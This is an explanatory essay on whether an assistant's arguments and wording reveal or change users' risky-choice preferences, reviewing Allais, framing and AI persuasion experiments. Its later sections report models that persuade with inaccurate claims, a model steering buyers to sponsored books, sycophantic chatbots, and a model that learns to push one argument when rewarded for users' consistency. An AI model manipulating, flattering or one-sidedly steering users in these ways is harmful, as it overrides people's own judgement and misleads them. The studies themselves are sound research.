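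These experiments give an assistant no grounds for telling an Allais user that most people come to see the pattern as a mistake, and no firm grounds for saying that most would defend it. On the Ohio branch independence question, where every option was risky, participants changed their gambles in 12 of 22 conflicts, and none simply dropped the axiom. On the Bonn problems, one of which offered a sure €15, participants made 58 intentional violations and six mistakes. The difference is consistent with certainty being part of what people want to keep, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. By Gilboa's test, users who would call their violation a mistake and users who would defend it are both too common to ignore.

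An assistant can be more confident about some other conflicts. For example, if a user's preference between two flats flips because a third, clearly worse flat is added to the list, the evidence suggests the user may well want to know. The table gives the results for each axiom. The Ohio percentages cover only conflicts involving people who had accepted the axiom, and exclude the few unusual revisions. The Bonn percentages cover only clear violations.

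| Axiom | Nielsen and Rehbeck: what people did about a conflict | Bayle and colleagues: did people revise more for the axiom than for its reverse? | Herweg and colleagues: intentional share of clear violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 78% changed gambles, 2% dropped the axiom, 19% left it | Yes, in the original data and in a new experiment | Not tested |
| Transitivity | 66% changed gambles, 5% dropped the axiom, 17% left it | Yes | 73% |
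| Consistency | 79% changed gambles, none dropped the axiom, 13% left it | No reliable difference, with very few cases | 75% |
| Branch independence | 55% changed gambles, none dropped the axiom, 41% left it | No reliable difference, though the original method finds one | 91% |
| Independence | 34% changed gambles, 16% dropped the axiom, 47% left it | No reliable difference, in the laboratory or online | Not tested |
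| Dominance | 29% changed gambles, 21% dropped the axiom, 49% left it | No reliable difference | 45% |

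## Whether argument reveals a preference or changes it

In the Ohio and Bonn experiments, participants saw a rule beside their own choices and nobody argued with them, whereas an assistant that corrects a user does argue. If the user then switches from D to C, the assistant can't tell from her reply whether the argument revealed what she wanted all along, whether it changed what she wants, or whether she still wants D and switched because disagreeing felt awkward.

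### Arguing against whatever people chose

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether arguments would change people's choices. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem with imaginary money. Those who violated the sure-thing principle then read an argument for following it, while those who followed it read Allais's argument for violating it. Everyone then chose again, and violating the principle was still the most common pattern. As Bayle and colleagues recount, most researchers came to think that such violations reflect stable preferences rather than mistakes. A study of 29 people with no real money at stake is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

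In a study published in 2024, the economists Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test with 147 volunteers from the University of Osnabrück. Herweg and colleagues describe this as one of the two main ways of finding out whether violations are mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck ask people to approve an abstract rule, while Humphrey and Kruse challenge a choice the person has just made.

Participants joined from home because of the pandemic. They made 30 choices between pairs of gambles, and two of those choices formed an Allais-type problem. The screen showed each gamble as a strip of lottery tickets from 1 to 100. Within each pair, tickets 26 to 100 paid the same amount in both gambles, so under the sure-thing principle only the first 25 tickets should matter.

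Participants then saw their two Allais-type choices again, next to the argument for the side they had not taken. They read that this was how some economists would interpret their behaviour, that they did not have to follow the economists, and that no answer was right or wrong. They then made both choices again. One of the 32 decisions was drawn at random for payment, and participants earned €13.05 on average, including €5 for taking part.

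| First choices | Argument they read | Followed the principle afterwards | Broke it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 followed the principle | Allais's | 54 | 33 |
| 60 broke the principle | Savage's | 32 | 28 |
| All 147 | | 86 | 61 |

After the arguments, 65 people (44%) switched sides. Almost equal numbers switched in each direction, so the number who followed the principle fell by only one, from 87 to 86. Looking only at these totals would give the impression that the arguments had no effect.

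The kind of violation also changed. Before the arguments, the two possible violations, the Allais pattern and its reverse, were about equally common. Afterwards, 50 people had the Allais pattern and 11 had the reverse. Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais was correct and that breaking the principle can be reasonable.

That conclusion needs some care, because only 17 of the 50 had the Allais pattern both times and had kept it after reading Savage's argument. Two had switched from the reverse pattern, and the other 31 had followed the principle until they read a defence of the Allais pattern. Nobody read a defence of the reverse pattern, and Humphrey and Kruse acknowledge that this could contribute to the imbalance.

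Humphrey and Kruse also call Allais's argument the more persuasive of the two because it changed more people's choices, but Savage's changed the choices of at least as large a share of the readers who had chosen against it. Of the 87 people who followed the principle and read Allais's argument, 31 (36%) switched to the Allais pattern. Only 16 people switched the other way after reading Savage's argument, but the switches that Humphrey and Kruse report imply that just 33 to 42 people with the Allais pattern read it, so between 38% and 48% of them switched.

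The result was stronger still for the reverse pattern, where at least 59% of the people who had started with it switched to following the principle. Humphrey and Kruse, who know of no argument in favour of the reverse pattern, suggest that people treat a violation as a mistake when they can find no good reason for it. An assistant could therefore be more confident about pointing out a reverse pattern than an Allais pattern, although some of the people who switched would probably have done so anyway.

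The clearest evidence of settled preferences comes from the 82 people who did not cross over. Of these, 54 kept following the principle after reading the case against it, and 17 kept the Allais pattern. So some people kept their Allais preferences after a direct challenge, as Allais expected, but they made up only about 12% of the participants.

Humphrey and Kruse announced a follow-up on the common ratio effect and published further evidence in 2025. Herweg and colleagues summarise the 2024 and 2025 papers as finding that people often keep choices that violate a principle and see those choices as reasonable in the circumstances. Humphrey and Meickmann had found similar results for stationarity, the principle that someone who prefers a larger, later payment to a smaller, sooner one should still prefer it when both are delayed by the same amount.

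### What a one-sided adviser would have produced

Humphrey and Kruse always argued against the participant, but an AI assistant with a fixed view would not. If its developers told it to help users be consistent, it would argue only with people who break the principle. The Osnabrück results are enough to estimate what such an assistant would achieve, assuming for now that people who hear no argument keep their choices.

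- An adviser that argues only for the principle keeps the 87 people who already follow it and gains 32 of the other 60. It ends with 119 of 147, or 81%.
- An adviser that argues only against the principle loses 33 of the 87 and gains nobody. It ends with 54 of 147, or 37%.

The same 147 people, with the same first choices, could therefore end up mostly following the principle or mostly breaking it, depending only on which argument the adviser uses. The difference is 44 percentage points. The Allais pattern also varies: 19 people (13%) would show it at the end under the first adviser, compared with between 64 and 73 (44% to 50%) under the second.

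Either adviser could then defend itself with results from its own users. The first could report that more than half of the people who broke the principle stopped breaking it as soon as someone explained it, and say that the explanation had only helped them see their mistake. The second could report that more than a third of the people who followed the principle dropped it once they understood what it ignored. Both reports would be accurate, but neither would include what the same people might have done after hearing the opposing argument.

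This is a serious problem for Gilboa's test. In Osnabrück, 32 people who had broken the principle wanted to change their choice, and so did 33 who had followed it, so both groups had been irrational by that test. Gilboa recommends preaching the classical theory, which works on some people, but Humphrey and Kruse found that preaching the opposite works too. A person's reaction to one argument can't show which choice they would endorse after hearing both.

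The calculation also applies to assistants without a doctrine. Suppose a developer never mentions the sure-thing principle but rewards a model when users end up with consistent plans. The model would learn to produce Savage's argument more often than Allais's, and its users would increasingly appear to accept the axioms.

### People who switch with no argument at all

The estimate assumed that people who hear no argument would choose the same way again, but many would not. Breig and Feldman (2019), in *Pre-Analysis Plan for Risky Mistakes and Revisions*, warn that if the randomness in people's repeated choices reflects mistakes, it could leave them much worse off.

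Some of the 65 people who switched in Osnabrück may therefore have been wavering, but nobody can tell how many, because no group repeated its choices without reading an argument. If a fifth of each group would have switched anyway, 17 of the 87 followers would have stopped following the principle and 12 of the 60 violators would have started. The adviser that argues for the principle would end with 102 people following it (69%), because it would do nothing to keep the 17. The adviser that argues against it would end with 66 (45%). The gap would shrink from 44 points to about 24. Each percentage point of such switching narrows the gap by one point, as long as the rate is the same in both groups.

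People who face the same choices repeatedly tend to move towards expected utility theory, so the rate of inconsistent choices probably does not stay the same. *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people in Britain and Germany chose from each of 15 sets of gambles five times. They received no feedback or new information, and could put off a choice at a small expected cost. In the last round, 40% chose as expected utility theory requires across all 15 sets, nearly twice the share in the first round. Violations of transitivity, independence and dominance all became less common, and people decided faster. Those who came to fit the theory had scored higher on tests of cognitive ability than those who never did.

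This looks like people working out what they want without anyone's help. It could also be partly habit, since someone who settles on a simple rule after a few rounds will choose faster and more consistently. The experiment also did not include Allais's problem. In each of the pairs that tested independence, the two gambles had the same average payout and neither offered a sure sum. The drift may be weaker when people can choose a sure sum.

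Herweg and colleagues list several other studies with similar results, including a 2024 paper by Breig and Feldman. In these studies, people either faced the same gambles over several rounds or could revise their earlier choices. Overall, the studies find that reconsidering a choice makes people more consistent with expected utility theory, even when nobody explains or recommends the axioms.

If that happened in Osnabrück, some of the 32 people who moved towards the principle would have done so without Savage's argument, so the figure probably overstates its effect. The 33 who moved away from the principle, by contrast, went against the usual trend.

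Of the 33 people who stopped following the principle, 31 switched to the Allais pattern, which they had just read a defence of, and two switched to the reverse. Random wavering should produce the two patterns about equally often, since changing either choice breaks the principle. If two people switched each way through wavering, Allais's argument would account for the other 29.

The Bonn experiment, in which everyone could revise their choices, provides a rough comparison. The percentages that Herweg and colleagues published imply that people followed the axiom at first in 568 of 948 cases, and switched to breaking it at the review in only seven of these. In the other 380 cases, people broke the axiom at first, and in between 73 and 213 of these (19% to 56%) they ended up following it. That range includes the 53% who moved towards the principle in Osnabrück. The comparison is rough because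 the Bonn participants kept their old choices unless they actively changed them, while those in Osnabrück had to choose afresh, which leaves more room for wavering. Even so, a second look hardly ever led people in Bonn to start breaking an axiom, while 38% in Osnabrück did so after reading an argument for it.

There is therefore better evidence that Allais's argument changed people's choices than that Savage's did. This should worry anyone who believes correction only helps people see what they already think. Savage's argument does little harm if it only speeds up a change that people would make by themselves, but Allais's argument seems to have led people to make a change they otherwise wouldn't have made.

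Wavering does not explain the Allais pattern in general. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues used a method that separates random choice from preference without assuming any particular theory of how people choose. In new experimental data, they found a systematic preference for the Allais type of violation and for the common ratio effect that noise could not explain. The even split in the first Osnabrück choices looks more like noise, but it comes from a single pair of problems. An assistant would be wrong to assume that a user who shows the Allais pattern is just undecided.

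Economists have had a similar debate about whether experience reveals preferences or changes them. Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people have consistent preferences, which they discover through practice and feedback. In the same year, Cox and Grether reported that one well-known inconsistency disappeared when people traded in market-like experiments. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer later found that market experience could also create new inconsistencies, depending on the kind of experience. It would be reasonable to say that people had discovered their preferences if practice always led them to the same ones, but neither practice nor argument has been that dependable.

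### Switching to please the adviser

Some participants may have switched only because the experimenter seemed to want them to. This demand effect is a particular danger when an experimenter gives someone one side of an argument and then asks the same question again, because most people would take that as a hint. Telling them that there are no right answers helps a little.

The payment also gave participants a small reason not to choose just to please the experimenter. Each repeated choice had a 1 in 32 chance of deciding the payment, so a person who gave up €1 of value on one to be agreeable lost about three cents on average.

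Humphrey and Kruse give two reasons for thinking that demand effects do not explain their results. One is that the arguments had different success rates: 53% of those who read Savage's argument switched to the other side, and 36% of those who read Allais's switched to the Allais pattern. People who switched only to please the experimenters should have done so equally often whichever argument they read, and a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

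This shows at most that something besides obligingness was at work, and obliging readers could still account for much of both figures. The comparison also mixes two groups, since Savage's 53% includes people who started with the reverse pattern and may have had little attachment to it. Among those who started with the Allais pattern, Savage's argument persuaded between 38% and 48%. Chance could explain the difference between that range and 36%, so equal obligingness could explain both rates.

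Their other reason is stronger. In a 2022 doctoral thesis, Kruse compared people who read only the argument against their choices with people who read both arguments. The two groups were equally likely to switch. If people had switched because they were following the only advice they saw, those who read both arguments should have switched less. The result does not completely rule out demand effects, because both groups may have taken the repeated question as an invitation to change something.

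Nielsen and Rehbeck say that their method is less open to this problem because participants face a conflict within their own decisions rather than an argument from an authority. But Herweg and colleagues quote a 2021 paper by Benjamin and others, which objects that the design pushes people to endorse the axioms and removes any push in the opposite direction. Humphrey and Kruse pushed some participants one way and others the opposite way. They also point out that an authority's influence is sometimes what researchers need to study, for instance when a government wants to nudge people. An AI assistant is in much the same position as the experimenter, and may have more influence if users think it knows more than they do.

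Kruse's result is awkward for an assistant that points out conflicts in a balanced way. If people switch just as often after reading both arguments as after reading only the opposing one, then the opposing argument causes the switch, and the argument for their own side does not hold them back. They may already have thought of it. An assistant that gives both arguments, but only to users who break the principle, could then move as many of them as one that gives only Savage's. On the simplest assumption, either assistant would end with 81% of people following the principle. If it gave both arguments to everyone, the figure would be about 59%, as in the actual experiment.

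### How to separate discovery from persuasion

A better experiment would start as Humphrey and Kruse's did, with everyone making the two choices. A control group would then spend a few minutes on something unrelated and choose again. Switches in this group would come from wavering and second thoughts, so subtracting their number from the number in the other groups would give the effect of the arguments.

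Everyone else would read both arguments in a random order, whatever they had chosen, so the adviser couldn't decide the result by picking a side. If most people who read Savage's argument last ended up following the principle, and most who read Allais's last ended up breaking it, they would be responding to whichever argument was most recent. If the order made no difference and people still changed their choices more than the control group did, it would be more plausible that they were weighing the reasons.

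The experimenters would also have to retest people later. Humphrey and Kruse measured choices straight after the argument, so nobody knows how many of the 65 would have made the new choices again after a month. At the retest, the same people would face a similar problem with different sums and no arguments on the screen. Those who had switched out of politeness would have less reason to keep it up, especially if someone new ran the session. Half of the group could see percentages and half tickets, because, as Dietrich and colleagues observed about Savage, the way someone looks at the offers can produce the preference. A person who follows the principle with tickets but breaks it with percentages does not have a settled preference.

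Either result would still leave some doubt. A person whose switch fades might have made a real discovery about what they wanted and then forgotten it, as people forget much of what they learn. Persuasion might also produce a switch that lasts, since advertisers, teachers and friends can all give people new wants that persist for years.

Sugden raises a more basic doubt, about whether people have hidden preferences at all. If a user had no consistent preference about these gambles before the conversation, the argument had nothing to reveal, and no experiment can test whether it revealed it. An experiment can still measure whether her new choice depends on who spoke to her, in what order and how recently. The less it depends on these things, the stronger her claim to have made up her own mind.

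An assistant has no control group for a single user, but it can use parts of this design. When a user says, "You're right, I'll take C," the assistant can give her the best reason for D and ask whether she still wants to switch, which takes half a minute. If the decision can wait, it can suggest that she keep both offers open and look at them again the next morning without the argument in front of her.

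## Choices that depend on how the options are worded

An assistant that makes no arguments still has to describe the options, and rewording them can be enough to reverse what people choose. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another as deaths.

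| Group | Sure programme | Gamble | Chose the sure programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 students | 200 people will be saved | One-third chance that 600 people will be saved, two-thirds chance that nobody will be | 72% |
| 155 students | 400 people will die | One-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that 600 people will | 22% |

In both versions, the sure programme leaves 200 people alive and 400 dead, and the gamble is the same. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

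Their explanation comes from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point and each further life makes less difference than the one before. The first wording puts the starting point at 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain. The second puts it at no deaths, so every death is a loss. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a gain or loss feels as large as the square root of the number of lives:

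- As lives saved, the sure programme scores √200, or about 14.1, and the gamble scores one-third of √600, or about 8.2.
- As deaths, the sure programme scores −√400, or −20, and the gamble scores two-thirds of −√600, or about −16.3.

The sure programme wins in the first version and the gamble wins in the second.

### Why defenders of the Allais pattern call this an error

People who defend the Allais choices can point out that only one of the two offers includes a guaranteed million. The two versions of the disease problem offer the same programmes with the same results, and differ only in wording.

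Buchak's rule can justify the Allais pattern, but it doesn't justify switching programmes when the wording changes. With the cautious risk function r(p) = p² and a utility of 1 for each life saved, the sure programme is worth 200 and the gamble is worth (1/3)² × 600, or about 67. If outcomes are counted as deaths instead, the sure programme is worth −400. The gamble is worth its worst outcome, −600, plus the same 67, or about −533. The sure programme is worth about 133 more either way. Someone who loves risk would take the gamble both times, but no risk function makes the choice depend on the wording.

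Kahneman and Tversky (1984) point out in *Choices, Values, and Frames* that even analyses of rational choice that reject independence keep dominance and what they call invariance. Invariance requires that a person's preferences not depend on how someone describes the options.

One set of questions in the 1981 paper shows how similar the two kinds of reversal can be. Three groups chose between a smaller prize and a larger, less likely one. One participant in ten played for real money.

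1. In the first group, 78% chose $30 for sure over an 80% chance of $45.
2. The second group faced a game with two stages. There was a 75% chance that it would end at once with no prize, and a 25% chance of going on to the first group's choice. Participants had to choose before the game began, and 74% chose the $30.
3. In the third group, only 42% chose a 25% chance of $30 over a 20% chance of $45.

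The difference between the first and third groups is the common ratio effect, and someone who values certainty can defend it. But the second and third groups faced the same chances of the same prizes. The $30 in the two-stage game looks certain only if people ignore the first stage, so choosing it doesn't give a person the certainty they want. Tversky and Kahneman call this the pseudocertainty effect and say that it violates a "more fundamental" requirement than the certainty effect does. An assistant could therefore respect a user's taste for guarantees and still point out that the $30 is guaranteed only if the user reaches the second stage.

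### Whether the two versions mean the same thing

Some critics doubt that people in the disease problem are inconsistent. Someone who says they have £20 for a taxi may well have more, and a reader could similarly take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, the sure programme saves 200 people or more in the first version and 200 or fewer in the second.

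This could make the switch sensible. Suppose a reader expects the sure programme to save about 250 people in the first version and about 150 in the second. The gamble saves 200 on average in both. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible should then choose the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second. Fisher (2017) examines explanations of this type, which trace the effect to a difference in what the sentences mean. Macchi and Zulato, in *Numbers do not add up!*, discuss a well-known problem in which people choose between cancer treatments. They similarly suspect that the version about deaths, which gives the figures as running totals, misleads people.

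The objection may explain part of the effect, but there is reason to doubt that it explains all of it. The instructions told participants to treat the figures as exact scientific estimates. Kahneman and Tversky report that people shown their own conflicting answers were typically puzzled, though anyone who had read "at least" into the figures could easily have explained the conflict. The objection also doesn't apply to the two-stage game, because 25% of 80% is 20% on any reading.

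Listeners may also treat the wording as a hint. A surgeon who mentions only the survival rate might seem to be recommending the operation, and users could take an assistant's wording the same way. An assistant can avoid much of this ambiguity by giving both numbers, such as "200 of the 600 people will live and 400 will die".

### Thinking harder, and seeing both versions

If framing effects came from carelessness, an assistant could simply ask users to think again. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, tested that explanation with 365 Princeton undergraduates and seven framing problems. Each student saw one version of a problem. Half had to explain their choices, and all filled in a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking.

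Students who enjoyed thinking were just as susceptible to the wording as other students, and having to give reasons didn't help either. In the disease problem, 28% of students chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 68% did when they were described as deaths. Across the problems, 63% of answers went in the direction expected from the wording, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In a problem about cancer treatment, the wording made a clear difference only among students who had to give reasons. Other researchers had found a smaller effect in the disease problem after making people consider it for 50 minutes, but a gap of 18 percentage points remained.

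In a second study, 292 students answered both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart. This time 72% gave the same answer twice, including 79% of those who most enjoyed thinking and 65% of the rest. The wording still affected their first answers: 25% of students who first read about lives saved chose the gamble, compared with 57% of those who first read about deaths. The students who most enjoyed thinking showed this effect too. They were consistent because they matched their second answer to their first, not because they were unaffected by the wording.

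Counting the people who answer consistently can miss the influence of wording. Of the 28% who switched, three-quarters switched in the direction that the wording predicts. Together with the first answers, this implies that students who read about deaths second chose the gamble no more often than those who read about lives saved second. The first wording was still affecting their answers 50 minutes later, about as strongly as the second wording. A user who gives an assistant the same answer twice may therefore just be repeating a choice that the first description produced.

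Druckman (2001), in *Evaluating framing effects*, gave some people the disease problem with both the survival and mortality figures. Druckman treats their answers as a baseline, unaffected by either wording, for measuring how much each wording changes people's choices. This is a sensible method, but one wording still has to come first, and the order may affect the answers.

In *Framing, Fast and Slow*, Lawson, Larrick and colleagues gave 1,846 people six types of framing problem in two sessions at least a day apart. Some participants saw the two versions of a problem side by side, while others saw one version on each day. Seeing them side by side made people more consistent. But in a separate study that varied which version came first on the page, more people chose the sure option both times when the version about gains came first. The researchers conclude that people anchor on the first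 version they read and make their second answer fit it.

Advice from a trusted source could also produce matching answers. If a doctor the user trusts recommends the sure programme, the user may choose it under either description. The match would then show that the user trusts the doctor, who may also have been influenced by the wording.

### Asking people to reconsider

People might do better if someone showed them their conflicting answers and asked what they wanted to do. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tried this with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Each investment determined how much money they would have to spend each year from age 65. The students saw the same investments in several formats, including a two-stage gamble and a simple list of overall chances.

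If a student chose differently in two formats, the computer showed both choices and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different answers. Students who wanted the same answer in both then said which choice better matched their preference. Other students could keep both choices or swap them. To see whether the question alone made people change their answers, the researchers also asked it about pairs of choices that were already consistent.

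The main results come from the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later:

- Students revised 46% of their inconsistent pairs, but only 1.9% of the pairs that were already consistent.
- At the start, they were inconsistent in 22.4% of the cases where the format could have made a difference. By the end of the second session, the figure was 8.4%.
- For the two-stage format and the list of overall chances, inconsistency fell from 26.1% to 8.9%.
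- Violations of transitivity fell from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%.

Most people who see a conflict between two formats therefore seem to want to remove it, at least after several opportunities. But one kind of conflict didn't become less common. Some students chose differently at a later stage depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment, and they did so in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. We would expect this if a rejected guarantee can matter to a later choice. But Benjamin and colleagues tested one such explanation, that people judge later outcomes against the rejected sum, and it didn't fit the data.

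The students' choices also moved slightly towards riskier investments. When the researchers used a statistical model to separate taste for risk from random error, they found that average risk aversion stayed about the same, while the variance of the errors fell by roughly 70%. In the model, most students were willing to take the risks on offer, so their errors mostly led them to choose something too safe, and as they made fewer errors they chose risky options more often. The estimates of risk aversion are imprecise, and the model assumes that people's real preferences obey expected utility theory, so it can't show that they do.

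It is harder to say whether the students discovered what they wanted or changed it. When they explained their revisions, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake at first. Another 38% of their answers were "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the principle of consistency, since deliberation may have helped students who gave the second answer to understand their preferences. Taken literally, though, that answer describes a new preference.

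The second session gives some evidence that the revisions lasted. Students began it with fewer inconsistencies than they had at the start of the first session, but more than they had at its end. Agreement between the two sessions was also higher for their revised choices (72.2%) than for their original ones (68.1%). If the procedure had uncovered firm preferences, the difference would probably have been larger, even allowing for the different sums most students faced in the second session.

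The method may also work less well when the wording is about lives and deaths. Benjamin and colleagues mostly varied how they laid out an investment, and a student could check with simple arithmetic that two layouts described the same investment. In the disease problem, people can do the arithmetic and still feel drawn to a different option under each wording.

### Stable intuitions in conflict

In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, a post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, Knobe (2025) argues that framing effects don't show that almost anything can shift people's preferences. Psychologists once grouped framing with social priming, the supposed power of small cues such as a dirty desk to change people's moral judgements. Many priming results have since failed to replicate, while framing effects have held up well. If stray cues don't change people's judgements, framing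 needs a different explanation.

Knobe proposes that people have several intuitions that are each stable but can't all be right. In the disease problem there are three:

1. In the version about lives saved, the sure programme is the right choice.
2. In the version about deaths, the gamble is the right choice.
3. The right choice can't differ between the two versions.

Even after rereading both versions of the problem, Kahneman and Tversky's respondents wanted to avoid the risk when the outcomes were described as lives saved, take it when they were described as deaths, and give consistent answers to both. Decades later, Knobe reported having all three inclinations at once while thinking about the problem, and compared this to a visual illusion that persists after the viewer knows it is one.

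Knobe's introspection and those respondents' reactions don't show how common this conflict is. Most of the Princeton students gave the same answer twice and may have felt no conflict. But Knobe's account explains why thinking harder doesn't help, since more thought about one version only brings out the intuition that goes with it.

If Knobe is right, an assistant that tries to find what a user prefers regardless of the wording may find no such preference, as Sugden's doubt about the inner rational agent would suggest. The same doubt applies to Druckman's baseline, because people who read both versions may have formed their answer on the spot.

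There isn't always a neutral description to use instead, either. Business schools tell students to think about their total wealth rather than separate gains and losses, which gives them one way to describe every financial choice. Kahneman and Tversky ask what the equivalent would be for a public health programme. It could be the number of deaths from this disease, from all diseases or from every cause, and 400 deaths look much smaller when compared with all the deaths in a country.

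Some descriptions do hide an answer, however. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 150 people made two decisions together:

- The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000.
- The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Of the participants, 73% chose the sure gain with the risky loss, and only 3% chose the risky gain with the sure loss. When the amounts are combined, the popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in both cases. When another 86 people saw the combined figures, all of them chose the better pair.

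An assistant that notices a problem like this should do the addition and show the user the result. The user wanted to end up with more money and will almost certainly be glad to know. In the disease problem, neither programme dominates the other, so no calculation can settle which one the user should choose.

### How an assistant can word the options

An assistant can't avoid choosing some wording, but it can stop relying on only one. Suppose a user runs a firm with 60 employees and has to choose between two rescue plans. The assistant might write:

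> Plan 1 keeps 20 of the 60 jobs and cuts 40. Plan 2 has a one-third chance of keeping all 60 jobs and a two-thirds chance of cutting them all. People often prefer a plan like the first when they hear about jobs kept, and one like the second when they hear about jobs cut, although the wording doesn't change what either plan does. Does your preference change when you think about jobs kept and then about jobs cut?

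The first two sentences give both halves of every outcome, which also rules out the "at least" reading. The third points out the difference in wording, so a user who feels drawn both ways knows why. The question at the end follows Kahneman and Tversky's advice to test a preference by describing the problem in more than one way. Users can also do this themselves. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) conclude in a review that framing is powerful but its effects aren't inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue.

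This message still mentions the jobs kept before the jobs cut, so the assistant should vary the order between users. If 1,000 users responded to a single wording as the Princeton students first did, roughly 250 would take the gamble after reading about gains and 570 after reading about losses. An assistant that always used the same wording would push all of them the same way. If it chose the wording at random for each user, about 410 would take the gamble. Showing both versions should narrow the gap, but some of it would probably remain because people anchor on the version they read first.

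Varying the order protects users as a group, but each user still reads one version first. For an important decision, the assistant could ask again on another day, starting with the other version and without reminding the user what they chose. A user who makes the same choice on both days has a more stable preference than one who repeats an answer they have just given.

If the choice changes with the wording, the assistant has no reason to treat the later answer as the real one. It can ask about things that neither wording settles. For example, the owner might need at least 20 people to keep the firm's largest customer, or might have promised the staff that they would all keep their jobs or all lose them. Either fact could decide the matter, and even if the owner thinks of it only because the assistant asked, it is a better basis for the decision than whether the options were first described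 as jobs kept or jobs cut.

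## How far conversations with AI models change what people choose

An assistant that varies the order in which it describes two options avoids pushing all its users the same way. But a conversation gives the assistant many more chances to influence a choice.

Some researchers instruct a model to persuade people of something and measure how much those people change their minds. Others let people ask a model for advice without telling the model what to recommend. The persuasion experiments show how much an assistant could influence users if its developer wanted it to argue for consistency, while the advice experiments are closer to most users' conversations with AI.

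One of these experiments tested dominance, using a pair of investment funds, and it comes closest to showing what happens when a chatbot steers people away from a clearly inferior choice. None of them tested the Allais pattern, transitivity or a framing effect.

### Models told to persuade

In the largest persuasion experiments, published in 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues instructed 19 models to change the minds of UK adults on 707 political issues. The experiments included 76,977 participants and more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, so some people must have had more than one. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model for about nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

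A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's agreement with a statement by about 9 points, compared with 6 points for a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move agreement by 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who disagreed at first.

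Much of the persuasive effect came from facts, or what looked like facts. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving a model information about the person added less than half a point.

The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When instructed to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive.

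An argument about the Allais pattern needs only a few figures, which the user already has, so a model has fewer opportunities to make false claims. But training a model to win such arguments could still make it less accurate.

Moving a slider has no consequences, so these results don't show that people would act differently. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people in the UK. In the first of two experiments, people who talked to a persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who chatted with a model about a neutral topic. In the second experiment, which used different persuasion strategies, the difference was 19.7 points.

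The researchers found no correlation between how much an approach changed people's attitudes and how many signatures it produced. This finding is tentative because they compared only 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and eight strategies in the second. The eight strategies also raised signing by similar amounts, between 16 and 24 points, which left little variation for attitude change to explain.

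Two other findings strengthen the case. Instructing models to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but produced the fewest extra signatures. Attitudes shifted mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A model can therefore get people to act without changing their minds. Similarly, an Allais user might agree that the sure-thing principle is sensible and still take D, or switch to C without accepting the principle. A developer who measured only users' attitudes or only their choices would misjudge the assistant's effect.

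The effect was even larger in a study of shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) let people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search engine, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who talked to a model that promoted the sponsored ones. Labelling the books "Sponsored" made no significant difference.

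### Models asked for advice

The usual worry about AI advice is sycophancy, where the AI gives users mostly reasons for the option they already lean towards and they become more attached to it. If so, two users who start with opposite leanings should end up further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 people in the United States and 30 tasks from earlier research on decisions. People had to share money with a stranger, divide an investment between a savings account and a stock fund, or work out a tax bill, for example. Each person did ten tasks, in the following way:

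1. They read the task and said which way they were leaning, such as towards sending the stranger a lot of money or very little.
2. The computer assigned them at random to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic chatbot or no chatbot.
3. Those with a chatbot talked to it for up to four minutes. Their first message, which they could edit, described the task and their leaning.
4. They made their final decision, which in most tasks could affect their pay.

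The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it tended to flatter people in all 30 tasks. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chatbot, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary). The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both groups moved by similar amounts.

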